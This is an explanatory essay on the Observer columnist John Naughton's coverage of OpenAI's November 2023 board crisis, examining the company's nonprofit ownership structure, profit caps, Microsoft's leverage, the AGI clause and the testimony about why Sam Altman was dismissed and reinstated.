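# John Naughton on the OpenAI board crisis and Sam Altman

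## John Naughton and the five days in November 2023

John Naughton is an Irish academic and journalist who writes about technology for the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no explanation. Naughton published a comment piece that Sunday. He wrote about who owned and controlled the company, which he thought was more useful to look into than what Altman had done. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were off the board.

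### Naughton's work

Naughton is a systems engineer by background. CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre where he is a senior research fellow, describes him as a historian of the internet whose main interest is its effect on society. He wrote a well-known history of it, *A Brief History of the Future* (2000), and later *From Gutenberg to Zuckerberg*. Between 2013 and 2018 he helped direct two Cambridge research projects with the political theorist David Runciman, one on conspiracy and democracy and the other on technology and democracy. In 2020, according to the biography on his site, he and Steven Connor founded the university's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. The same biography lists him as an investor in technology start-ups, which is relevant to his criticism of the industry. *Professor John Naughton*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, also lists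 him as emeritus professor of the public understanding of technology at the Open University and head of a press fellowship programme at Wolfson College, Cambridge.

"I've been an academic and a newspaper journalist all my working life," Naughton told the University of Cambridge for a feature. He described this as having a foot in both graves, a phrase he borrowed from Conor Cruise O'Brien, another Irish columnist on the Observer. Naughton was the paper's television critic before he moved to writing about the internet, which he was doing by the summer of 2000. *Sex and drugs and serious thought* (2000), a review in Times Higher Education, noted that his column alternated between wonder at the new medium and scorn for people who thought they could "abuse it, exploit it or dominate it". His target at the time was the British home secretary, whose surveillance bill could have sent people to jail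 for losing the key to their encrypted files.

By 2023 Naughton's targets were mostly companies. His blog, Memex 1.1, is named after a document-linking machine imagined by the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and goes out as a newsletter on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. On Mondays he usually reprints the opening of the previous day's column, so the blog gives a fair picture of his concerns. *Wednesday 6 December, 2023*, a page that gathers three weeks of posts, covers software that times and directs workers, whether Google's scans of library books will outlast Google, and industry lobbying against the European Union's AI Act. In the column on lobbying, he estimated that only about 20 firms could afford to build the largest AI models, and he added on the blog that they also had money to spend on lobbying. *Wednesday 20 December, 2023* includes a column on a San Francisco jury's antitrust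 verdict against Google. He took some comfort from the verdict because it showed that the old anti-monopoly laws still worked. He was gloomier in a post of 13 December, where he set "the incapacity of liberal democracies to rein in corporations" beside the danger of climate catastrophe.

He was much less worried about AI as a threat to human survival. On 11 December he called those risks overblown and recommended Runciman's book *The Handover*. *The Handover* describes states and corporations as superhuman machines that people have lived under for at least 150 years. Naughton therefore came to the OpenAI story with a settled distrust of large companies and little interest in existential risk from AI, and his coverage is best read with both in mind.

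### The board and what it controlled

Altman helped start OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, as the Associated Press recounted in Fortune's *Why Sam Altman's removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023). Eight years later that charity, OpenAI Inc, was still the nonprofit parent of a much larger group. Its board governed the whole group, including the capped-profit company that took outside investors' money.

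The directors of a charity owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for another party's benefit or for the charity's purpose, not for their own gain. For OpenAI, that purpose was its stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it came, would benefit all of humanity. AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

OpenAI's board had six members on the morning of 17 November. A commenter in *A torrid love affair with GPT-5 has not been ruled out* (2023), a MetaFilter discussion thread that began within hours of the news, grouped them by whether they worked for the company. The three who did were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur;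 and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The board had once been bigger. Willison (2023), in *22nd November 2023*, summarised newspaper reporting that the directors had quarrelled for more than a year, partly over who should replace departed members, and that this had left only six of them. The three outsiders could not outvote the three employees, so they needed one employee's vote to remove Altman. Sutskever sided with them, which left Altman and Brockman outnumbered four to two.

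### From dismissal to return

In a short statement on Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman would leave his job as chief executive and his seat on the board, because a review had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in their work. The board gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chair. The board expected him to stay on as an employee and report to the new chief executive, but he resigned the same day. Tsai (2023), in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*, reproduced the statement and added a guess that many people were making that evening: "It sounds like there's something really bad." Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, reportedly did not know the announcement was coming.

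On Saturday the argument became public. *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, quoted Brockman's written response, "Sam and I are shocked and saddened by what the board did." Talk of Altman's return went on through the weekend but at first came to nothing. Altman later dated the decision to join Microsoft to Sunday evening in California, which was Monday morning in London.

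Monday 20 November was the busiest day of the five. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. OpenAI's board replaced Murati, who went back to being chief technology officer, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. Boing Boing (2023) counted three chief executives in three days. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed an open letter demanding that the board resign and threatening a mass move to Microsoft if it did not. Gruber (2023) pointed out that the signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who had been the fourth vote. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," Sutskever wrote, and he promised to do what he could to reunite the company. The Verge reported the same day that Altman and Brockman might still return to OpenAI instead of joining Microsoft.

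On Wednesday 22 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive with a new "initial board" of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined, and D'Angelo kept his seat. In *OpenAI Rewind*, Thingelstad (2023) set that night's statements side by side. Altman thanked Nadella for his support and said he looked forward to building on the partnership with Microsoft. Nadella called the changes to the board a "first essential step".

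Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo was the only member to stay. The new board had no OpenAI employees because Altman and Brockman had agreed to return without their seats. Altman had also accepted an internal investigation into the conduct, still unknown outside the company, that led up to the dismissal. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) reported this condition the same day.

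### What Naughton wrote, and when

Naughton's comments on OpenAI from these months are brief and scattered, and their dates matter because the facts changed so fast. He published two pieces in the Observer and three blog posts in the weeks around the crisis, and another Observer column the following spring.

| Date | Text | Where things stood |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2023 | *Sam Altman was the trusted face of AI. OpenAI though, is much more complex*, Observer | Two days after the dismissal, before Microsoft's offer |
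| 24 November 2023 | Blog post looking back at that piece | Two days after Altman's return |
| 27 November 2023 | Blog note on an old New Yorker profile of Altman | New board named, investigation still to come |
| 29 November 2023 | Blog note on the old board's dilemma | One week after the return |
| 10 December 2023 | *ChatGPT's disruptive year*, Observer (online 9 December) | Altman in charge again for under three weeks |
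| 21 April 2024 | *The big tech firms want an AI monopoly*, Observer | Five months after the return |

Naughton wrote the piece of 19 November in addition to his regular column, which ran the same Sunday and dealt with the monitoring of workers. A Sunday paper goes to press on Saturday, so he had about a day to write it, and he observed in it that nobody seemed to know anything. Microsoft's offer, the staff letter and the new board all came later. He therefore drew on the company's history, and he thought that anyone who wanted to design an ownership structure full of conflicts would find OpenAI's "byzantine arrangements" hard to beat.

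Five days later, on 24 November, Naughton wrote that even "with the 20-20 vision of hindsight" he seemed to have reached the heart of the matter. He now stated it as a rule that when ethical concerns and the profit motive collide, "in neoliberal capitalism the latter always wins". (Neoliberalism is his usual word for the free-market thinking that Western governments took up from the 1970s.) This is a larger claim than the one in the passage he reprinted beneath it, which said that OpenAI's structure had conflicts of interest and of responsibility built into it. Those conflicts could in principle have been resolved either way, and Naughton wrote that profit always wins only after he knew the outcome.

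In the same post, Naughton recommended the transcript of a conversation about *The Handover* between Runciman and the journalist Helen Lewis, held at the Cambridge Union on the Sunday Naughton's piece appeared. Lewis asked what OpenAI was worth without Altman. Runciman answered that Silicon Valley likes stories about brilliant founders, but that a person with only a brilliant idea will take over nothing but a shed, and that the corporate structure around the idea takes over the world. Naughton had read Runciman's book in draft and had worked with him for years, and they shared an instinct to look past Altman to the company.

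Naughton kept writing about Altman, though, and his blog notes are sharper than his newspaper pieces. On 27 November he linked to a New Yorker profile in which Altman talked about stockpiling guns, gold and antibiotics against the end of the world, and remarked that it "ain't reassuring". He introduced Altman as "the guy Microsoft has now installed" to reach AGI. This was factually loose, since Altman had returned to OpenAI under an agreement with its board and the Microsoft job had lapsed, but it is at least arguable as a view of who held the power. He also defined AGI loosely, as "superintelligent machines", which is a higher bar than matching people at most intellectual work. In a post of 18 December he doubted that ever more machine learning would lead to AGI, but added that this was "just an opinion".

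Naughton's note of 29 November is a rough joke. He recommended an essay about the Berlin hotel whose board met in 1932 to decide whether to keep housing Adolf Hitler, and offered it as a counterpoint to the dilemma OpenAI's directors faced with their own "challenging resident". He put "altruistic" in quotation marks when describing the board, so he evidently was not treating the directors as heroes either.

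In his December column, Naughton looked back over the year since ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Before then, he wrote, nobody outside the technology world had heard of Altman. By April 2024 his subject was the industry as a whole. His *Friday 26 April, 2024* reprints part of a column that lists large investments in AI companies. The list begins with the $13 billion that Microsoft had reportedly put into OpenAI, and includes Amazon's $4 billion and Google's $500 million in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He noted that venture capital firms had supplied only $9 billion of the $27 billion that went into AI start-ups in 2023. He thought the spending showed that each technology giant wanted to secure a monopoly before the others did, and he looked to Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, to restrain them.

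## How OpenAI's ownership structure created conflicting duties

In his piece of 19 November 2023, Naughton warned that the manner of OpenAI's chief executive is no guide to whether the company deserves trust. He borrowed the point from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry.

Naughton makes his argument about ownership through a short history. In 2019 the original charity set up a business that could take investors' money but had a duty to serve the charity's mission. Microsoft then put in billions of dollars. Its rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and the charity's six directors would decide whether AGI existed. Readers can now check most of this against OpenAI's own documents and testimony from the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose came to trial.

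### The charity and its money

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Sutskever was its research director and Brockman its chief technology officer, with seven other engineers and scientists as founding members. Altman and Musk were co-chairs. A separate list of donors included the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, Amazon's cloud division and the Indian technology firm Infosys. These four backed OpenAI but did not found it, although Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, called Hoffman a co-founder.

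Kahn also wrote that the backers had endowed OpenAI with $1 billion, but they had only promised it. OpenAI (2024) put its cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, gives a slightly lower figure of $130.5 million. OpenAI also received free or discounted computing worth $1.8 million from Amazon, one of the announced donors, and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google, which were not on the list. Even with the computing, the known total is roughly a quarter of the pledge.

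By 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Donors were not going to give that much, and a charity can't sell shares. "So we needed some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much," Altman said in 2023.

### A single duty, and many people with other interests

*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law specialists Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, describes the arrangement that followed. The nonprofit parent owned a small company that acted as general partner of OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business, and the limited partners, here the employees and outside investors, mainly supply money or work and share in the returns. OpenAI LP owned most of a third company, OpenAI LLC, and Microsoft owned a minority stake in it. The nonprofit's board controlled all three companies.

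On paper, the board's duties did not conflict. OpenAI (2019) described the capped-profit company's "primary fiduciary obligation" as advancing the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. The operating agreement of OpenAI LLC advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The Charter even promised that OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first, which meant investors' money could end up helping a rival.

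Almost everyone the directors depended on had other interests. Employees held stakes that would rise with the company's value. Hoffman sat on the charity's board in 2019 while his charitable foundation was an investor in the business. OpenAI anticipated this problem and allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes. Those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might diverge.

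In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, Altman presented such safeguards in May 2023 as proof that OpenAI would stay focused on its mission. One was a board with a majority of independent members. Six months later, only three of the board's six directors did not work for OpenAI.

In December 2024, when OpenAI argued for a new structure, it complained that the existing one did not let its directors give direct weight to the interests of the mission's financial backers. Yet the company had to keep raising money from those backers. This is close to Naughton's point about conflicts of responsibility, but OpenAI drew the opposite lesson and proposed loosening the directors' duty.

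### How the profit cap worked

The cap limited each investor's total return to a multiple of their investment. For the first round, the multiple was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit parent would receive the other $2 billion.

The charity would get nothing from the cap unless OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. TechCrunch said at the time that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have met many of the same goals. OpenAI answered such doubts by saying that AGI would be worth many times the cap, which would leave most of the value for humanity.

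The profit cap of 100 times the amount invested applied only to the first round, whose investors included Hoffman's foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. That round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could receive a total of just over $10 billion. Later investors negotiated their own caps. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Microsoft invested after the first round, and in 2019 OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap.

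The trial filled that gap. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported on a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to its board, which projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the total investment of $13 billion. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* explained that the $92 billion was a "target redemption amount", which would grow with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Four rises of 20% would take it to about $191 billion before inflation. Nadella confirmed the figures in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

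The caps were a weak limit because they were set to more than double in four years, and they did not last that long. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 abolished them and gave every holder ordinary shares. Altman testified that OpenAI dropped the caps only after its leaders changed their minds about what the company needed to stay competitive.

### What Microsoft held

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). These investments did not make Microsoft OpenAI's owner. Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that Microsoft had a "significant but not majority" stake in the for-profit business and was entitled to a seat on the charity's board, but had not taken it. None of the six directors in November 2023 came from Microsoft.

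Microsoft's contracts gave it much more than its stake suggests. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), the three deals gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the right to sell its own. The deals also allowed Microsoft to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and gave it the right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how the technology reached the market. Microsoft earned money from OpenAI's payments for cloud computing, a share of profits and its equity.

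Nadella told the jury that Microsoft's responsibility was to its own shareholders and that it had negotiated the best deal it could get. There was nothing improper in that. But it meant that the partner on which OpenAI relied for computers and cash had a legal duty pointing one way, while OpenAI's directors had one pointing another. Nadella was nervous about the dependence too. In an internal email of April 2022 he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had let a small supplier called Microsoft provide the software for its personal computers.)

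### Who would decide that AGI existed

The AGI clause was meant to settle which duty took priority if OpenAI reached its goal. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces its wording from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. By November 2023, OpenAI was saying that its six directors would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would cover only the technology that came before it (quoted in Fanatical Futurist, *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI*, 2023). Matt Levine, a finance columnist, imagined the board sending investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to work for humanity.

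Naughton's account matches OpenAI's own description, but his wording was loose, as it would be on his blog the following week. He used "superintelligent" to mean having human capacity, when the word normally refers to machines far beyond it. The Charter's definition of AGI lies between the two, roughly where Naughton put the threshold: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under that definition, Microsoft could lose its claim on new systems long before anything superintelligent in the usual sense appeared.

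Naughton could not have known about a second definition of AGI, which the news outlet The Information reported in December 2024. It came from an unpublished 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. The caps imply a similar sum, with $92 billion for Microsoft and a little over $10 billion for the first round. This is only arithmetic, but it suggests that the test was meant to preserve Microsoft's access until OpenAI could afford to pay it in full.

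If the report is accurate, the directors had much less freedom than OpenAI's public description implied. Any declaration that AGI had arrived would have had to meet a financial test, whatever they thought of the technology. This strengthens Naughton's case, because the term that was supposed to put the mission above money depended on a financial measure.

It is also doubtful that all six directors could have voted. The 2019 rule barred anyone with a financial stake from decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, and cutting off the largest investor is a clear example. Sutskever certainly had a stake, which he valued at about $5 billion in November 2025. If the rule still applied in 2023, a smaller group would have made the decision, probably made up mainly of the three outsiders.

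### Why the directors dismissed Altman

Naughton acknowledged that the dismissal might have had nothing to do with AGI or with these conflicts. The directors' own explanations support his caution, at least on AGI. When Toner left the board at the end of November 2023, she wrote that the decision "was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", Tech Monitor reported. She denied any wish to slow OpenAI's work. In video testimony for the 2026 trial, she again declined to name a single cause. In remarks carried by CBS News, she said the board had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

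Altman's removal began partly with Sutskever bringing his own concerns to Toner, according to her testimony in Newsday. Sutskever had been thinking about it for at least a year. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) described the 52-page document he prepared at the board's request, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever also wrote that Altman had created an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. The four directors relied partly on this document when they voted.

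Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's recorded testimony that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always". Futurism reported her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the company to skip certain safety steps, which was false as far as she knew. Yet Murati had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his removal because she feared the company would fall apart.

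Shivon Zilis, a former director, added that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with the board. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence warrants some caution.

A month before this testimony, the New Yorker had published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the investigation drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who left to co-found Anthropic, a rival. Farrow and Marantz called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, welcomed the article as a much stronger version of the case he had been making.

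These accounts agree, but they are not independent. Toner heard from Sutskever, Sutskever had compared notes with Murati, and the New Yorker used Sutskever's memos. Several of the sources now run competing companies. But Sutskever's remaining stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion when he testified, so he had a strong financial reason not to damage it. Murati's testimony is perhaps the most persuasive, because she saw the conduct at first hand and still opposed the dismissal.

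None of this shows that the directors acted because of Microsoft or because AGI was close. Their decision was still connected to OpenAI's structure, because three of the four who voted had no job there and depended on its executives to tell them what was going on. They could not enforce the Charter, or judge whether a product was safe to release, if the chief executive kept information from them. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that if the directors were worried about losing their ability to supervise Altman, removing him was a responsible way to exercise their fiduciary duty. OpenAI's safeguards worked only if its chief executive was honest with the board, so Altman's character mattered more than Naughton allowed when he urged readers to focus on the company instead.

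Altman rejects the charge. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury, which later sided with him against Musk. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that he admitted to lying occasionally and to having heard people call him deceptive. He attributed his differences with the board to "misunderstandings", and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He also doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason for his dismissal, pointing out that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning".

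## Why the board could not make the dismissal stick

Naughton's piece of 19 November 2023 presented Microsoft as the party at risk. It had put billions of dollars into a company whose directors it did not choose, and those directors could one day use the AGI clause against it. Confino (2023) made much the same point the next day in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, noting that the board could dismiss its chief executive without anyone's consent, even its biggest investor's. Nadella learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. He rang D'Angelo for an explanation and reportedly got only the phrase about candour that was about to appear in the board's statement.

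Microsoft had even used OpenAI's governance structure as a selling point. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked a conference in Paris on 10 November whether people would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company that one man controls. The question was a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

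By 22 November the board had reversed itself, although it still had the legal power to appoint whomever it liked as chief executive. It could not make anyone work for that person, and it had no ready substitute for Microsoft's computers and money.

### An experiment that became a business

The opening of Naughton's 10 December column, which he reprinted in *Monday 11 December, 2023*, describes a technology industry going about its usual business in the autumn of 2022. Elon Musk was driving advertisers away from Twitter, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just gone bankrupt. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and "everything changed". Naughton found it strange that even weeks earlier ChatGPT "wasn't a product".

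OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview", according to Capital Brief's *From accident to US$86 billion startup*. The company wanted to get the public used to the technology and to collect data, and it quickly had 100 million users. As a result, a year later the directors were supervising a famous consumer business, with employees whose stakes were worth a great deal and a partner that had built OpenAI's models into Word and Outlook.

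In Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson described ChatGPT as OpenAI's "trump card" in its dealings with Microsoft. He also mentioned reports that the directors may have had second thoughts about the incentives ChatGPT had created, though any such doubts came a year late.

### How the pressure built

OpenAI still needed Microsoft's computers and money, and Fortune (2023) reported during the crisis that Microsoft had delivered only part of the $13 billion it had committed. On the Friday of the dismissal, Microsoft executives reportedly discussed three options on a video call. They could support Murati as interim chief executive and press the board to change its mind, or at least explain itself. If the board refused, they could use their leverage, including the unpaid billions, to bring Altman back and replace directors. Or they could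 hire Altman and his best colleagues and rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, which would then own whatever they invented.

Rebuilding OpenAI was realistic because Microsoft already had a perpetual licence to its technology, so a new team would not have had to start from nothing. "We are below them, above them, around them," Nadella said of OpenAI, in a remark reprinted by Securitiex, a trading newsletter. He added that Microsoft would have all the rights and capability it needed if OpenAI disappeared the next day. The AGI clause was no defence against this because it could only keep some future system from Microsoft, whose leverage came from the models OpenAI had already built.

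On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft. Thompson wrote that one could argue Microsoft had just acquired OpenAI for nothing, with no risk of an antitrust case. But Microsoft had already paid billions. Gruber noted that neither man had officially signed, as Nadella admitted on television the same day. When asked who would be running OpenAI the next day, Nadella laughed because he didn't know.

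The offer mattered most for its effect on the staff. People who threaten to resign usually have to worry about where they will go next, but OpenAI's employees could all go to the same place and keep the same boss. Columbia Journalism Review counted more than 700 signatures on their letter within three days, over 90% of the workforce.

The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and buyers were unlikely to pay that for a company without its chief executive or most of its researchers. Employees who left would have given up much of what they hoped to sell, so they had more to gain from threatening to leave, as they did in the letter, than from leaving. But money doesn't fully explain the letter. Murati and Sutskever signed it even though both had complained about Altman's conduct, and Murati's testimony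 suggests she mainly feared that the company would collapse.

*OpenAI #16*, Zvi's 2026 newsletter on the company's history, quotes the New Yorker's account of the "government-in-exile" that Altman set up at his San Francisco house. Altman told the magazine that his phone records showed more than 12 hours of calls a day.

This left the directors with two bad options. If they held out, most of the staff would probably go to Microsoft, and the charity would control a company with hardly anyone in it. If they gave in, the charity would keep its formal control, but over a chief executive it had tried and failed to remove. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have given in. Gruber had been asking since the start of the affair who really controlled OpenAI. "The board thought it was them. It wasn't," he wrote on the day of Altman's return.

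### Microsoft's part in choosing the new board

On 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman exchanged text messages about possible directors with Nadella, Smith and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. The names stayed secret until Nadella testified at the Musk trial in May 2026. Bishop's GeekWire report *‘Strong, strong no’* goes through the uncensored messages.

Scott gave his "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. He himself suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. Scott offered, not very seriously, to leave Microsoft for six months and do the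 job himself.

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested as directors had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". That is a sensible aim for a large investor, but the charity's directors had a different responsibility.

By the evening Altman had a list of the three directors that OpenAI soon announced. Smith thought Summers "so mercurial" that the choice was too risky. Altman himself called the plan "bullshit", but said he wanted to save the company and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could phone Summers that night. Summers got the seat and kept it until November 2025.

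Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it held no formal position. Nadella replied that Altman had started the conversation and that the board was free to ignore his suggestions. The messages partly justify Naughton's remark that Microsoft had "installed" Altman, since Altman was seeking Microsoft's approval for the people who would supervise him. But "installed" is too strong, because Microsoft failed to keep Summers off the board, Altman and Brockman lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on to represent the old board. Altman evidently saw the list as a concession.

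A week later, on 29 November, OpenAI formally reinstated Altman, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, and gave Microsoft a nonvoting observer seat on the nonprofit's board. Slashdot's *Microsoft Joins OpenAI's Board With Sam Altman Officially Back As CEO* quoted The Verge as explaining that the seat gave Microsoft more visibility into the company but no official vote on big decisions. An observer could not have blocked a second dismissal, but Microsoft would have been much less likely to hear about it at the last minute.

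According to Gruber, people familiar with the negotiations said at the time that Microsoft wanted a seat on a larger board of up to nine members, but Nadella has since said that it did not want a board seat. Microsoft had just helped bring back a chief executive without having a seat, so perhaps a vote on the board mattered little to it.

### Whether a company can restrain itself

In the summer of 2023, Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." He was offering the board's power as a reason to trust OpenAI to regulate itself. When the board did fire him, the dismissal lasted until the following Wednesday.

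Naughton thought the board failed because profit always beats ethics under "neoliberal capitalism". He held this view of the industry before he knew how the crisis would end. On 20 November, in a post on the page *Wednesday 29 November, 2023*, he recommended an essay by Sherry Turkle, whom he called one of the great humanistic critics of technology. Turkle argued that Silicon Valley's companies had borrowed the language of 1960s idealism but wanted, above all, to make money. Her essay also contains the phrase "neoliberal capitalism", which Naughton used in his own verdict on OpenAI four days later. This general theory fits OpenAI fairly well, but it doesn't explain why four directors acted against the investors' interests, or whether they could have won if they had gone about it differently.

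Thompson also thought that money had won, and he was glad of it. He wrote that the biggest loss of the weekend, and a necessary one, was the "myth" that anything other than a for-profit corporation was the right way to organise such a business. Naughton subscribes to Thompson's newsletter and considers him one of the sharpest observers of the networked world, but he draws the opposite lesson. Thompson would remove the conflict by dropping the charity, while Naughton objects to what companies do when nothing restrains them. The Economist, in *Non-profit motives*, judged that a structure designed to resist pressure from investors "now seems unworkable". Marcus, in *No one person should be trusted here*, thought the for-profit company appeared to have overpowered the nonprofit that was meant to control it, though he allowed that the board's concerns might have had no substance.

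Many people thought that the directors had made a mess of firing Altman. Wade and Bach (2023), writing for the business school IMD, collected verdicts from social media such as "embarrassingly inept" and themselves saw "desperate amateurishness" in the affair. Nadella told the court that the board's handling of the dismissal was "amateur city". If the directors failed only because they were clumsy, a better-prepared board might have made the same structure work.

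The criticism is fair up to a point. The directors gave the staff no reason to support them, and D'Angelo reportedly told Nadella that Altman had committed no impropriety. They had some excuse for their secrecy because, according to Zvi, Sutskever was so afraid of Altman that he sent his evidence in disappearing messages. Some employees, especially those who had seen similar conduct, might not have signed the letter if the board had explained itself properly. Better handling would have improved the board's chances, but Microsoft would still have had its licence and the billions it had not yet paid OpenAI, and the share sale would still have been pending.

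The staff's revolt was a poor way to decide whether OpenAI should keep its promise to put its mission before its employees' financial stakes. The revolt can look like a fair check on the board, because four directors had made a drastic decision in private, nine out of ten employees rejected it, and many of them knew Altman better than the outside directors did. However, the employees were judging the decision without the board's evidence, and a good number stood to gain financially from reversing it.

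In May 2024, two of the directors who lost their seats, Toner and McCauley (2024), wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that they had joined the board cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's approach might become a model for others. They argued that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI, because it began as a nonprofit and the nonprofit stayed in charge. "Unfortunately it didn't work," they wrote, concluding that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should start building effective regulation at once.

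Toner and McCauley had an obvious interest in blaming the incentives instead of their own tactics. Taylor and Summers rejected the pair's account in a published reply and pointed out that their own first step had been to commission an outside review. Still, the argument does not depend on who was right about Altman. A board whose decisions stand only when investors and staff agree cannot protect the public from a decision that those groups like. "Cannot reliably withstand" is also a more careful claim than Naughton's "always wins", because it allows that a company might behave well for years and concerns only whether anyone should count on that.

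Naughton also wanted laws. In his column of 3 December 2023 he called the European Union's AI bill a landmark, the first serious attempt in the world to regulate AI according to the harm it could do, but the column was about how lobbying by technology companies was weakening the bill. He later wrote, in a post on the page *Friday 15 December, 2023*, that the world needed "a theory of incompetent systems", by which he meant systems that can't fix themselves. His examples included democracies that fail to control corporations. He was not writing about OpenAI there, but his doubt that governments can do this is a serious difficulty for Toner and McCauley's proposal that governments regulate AI companies.

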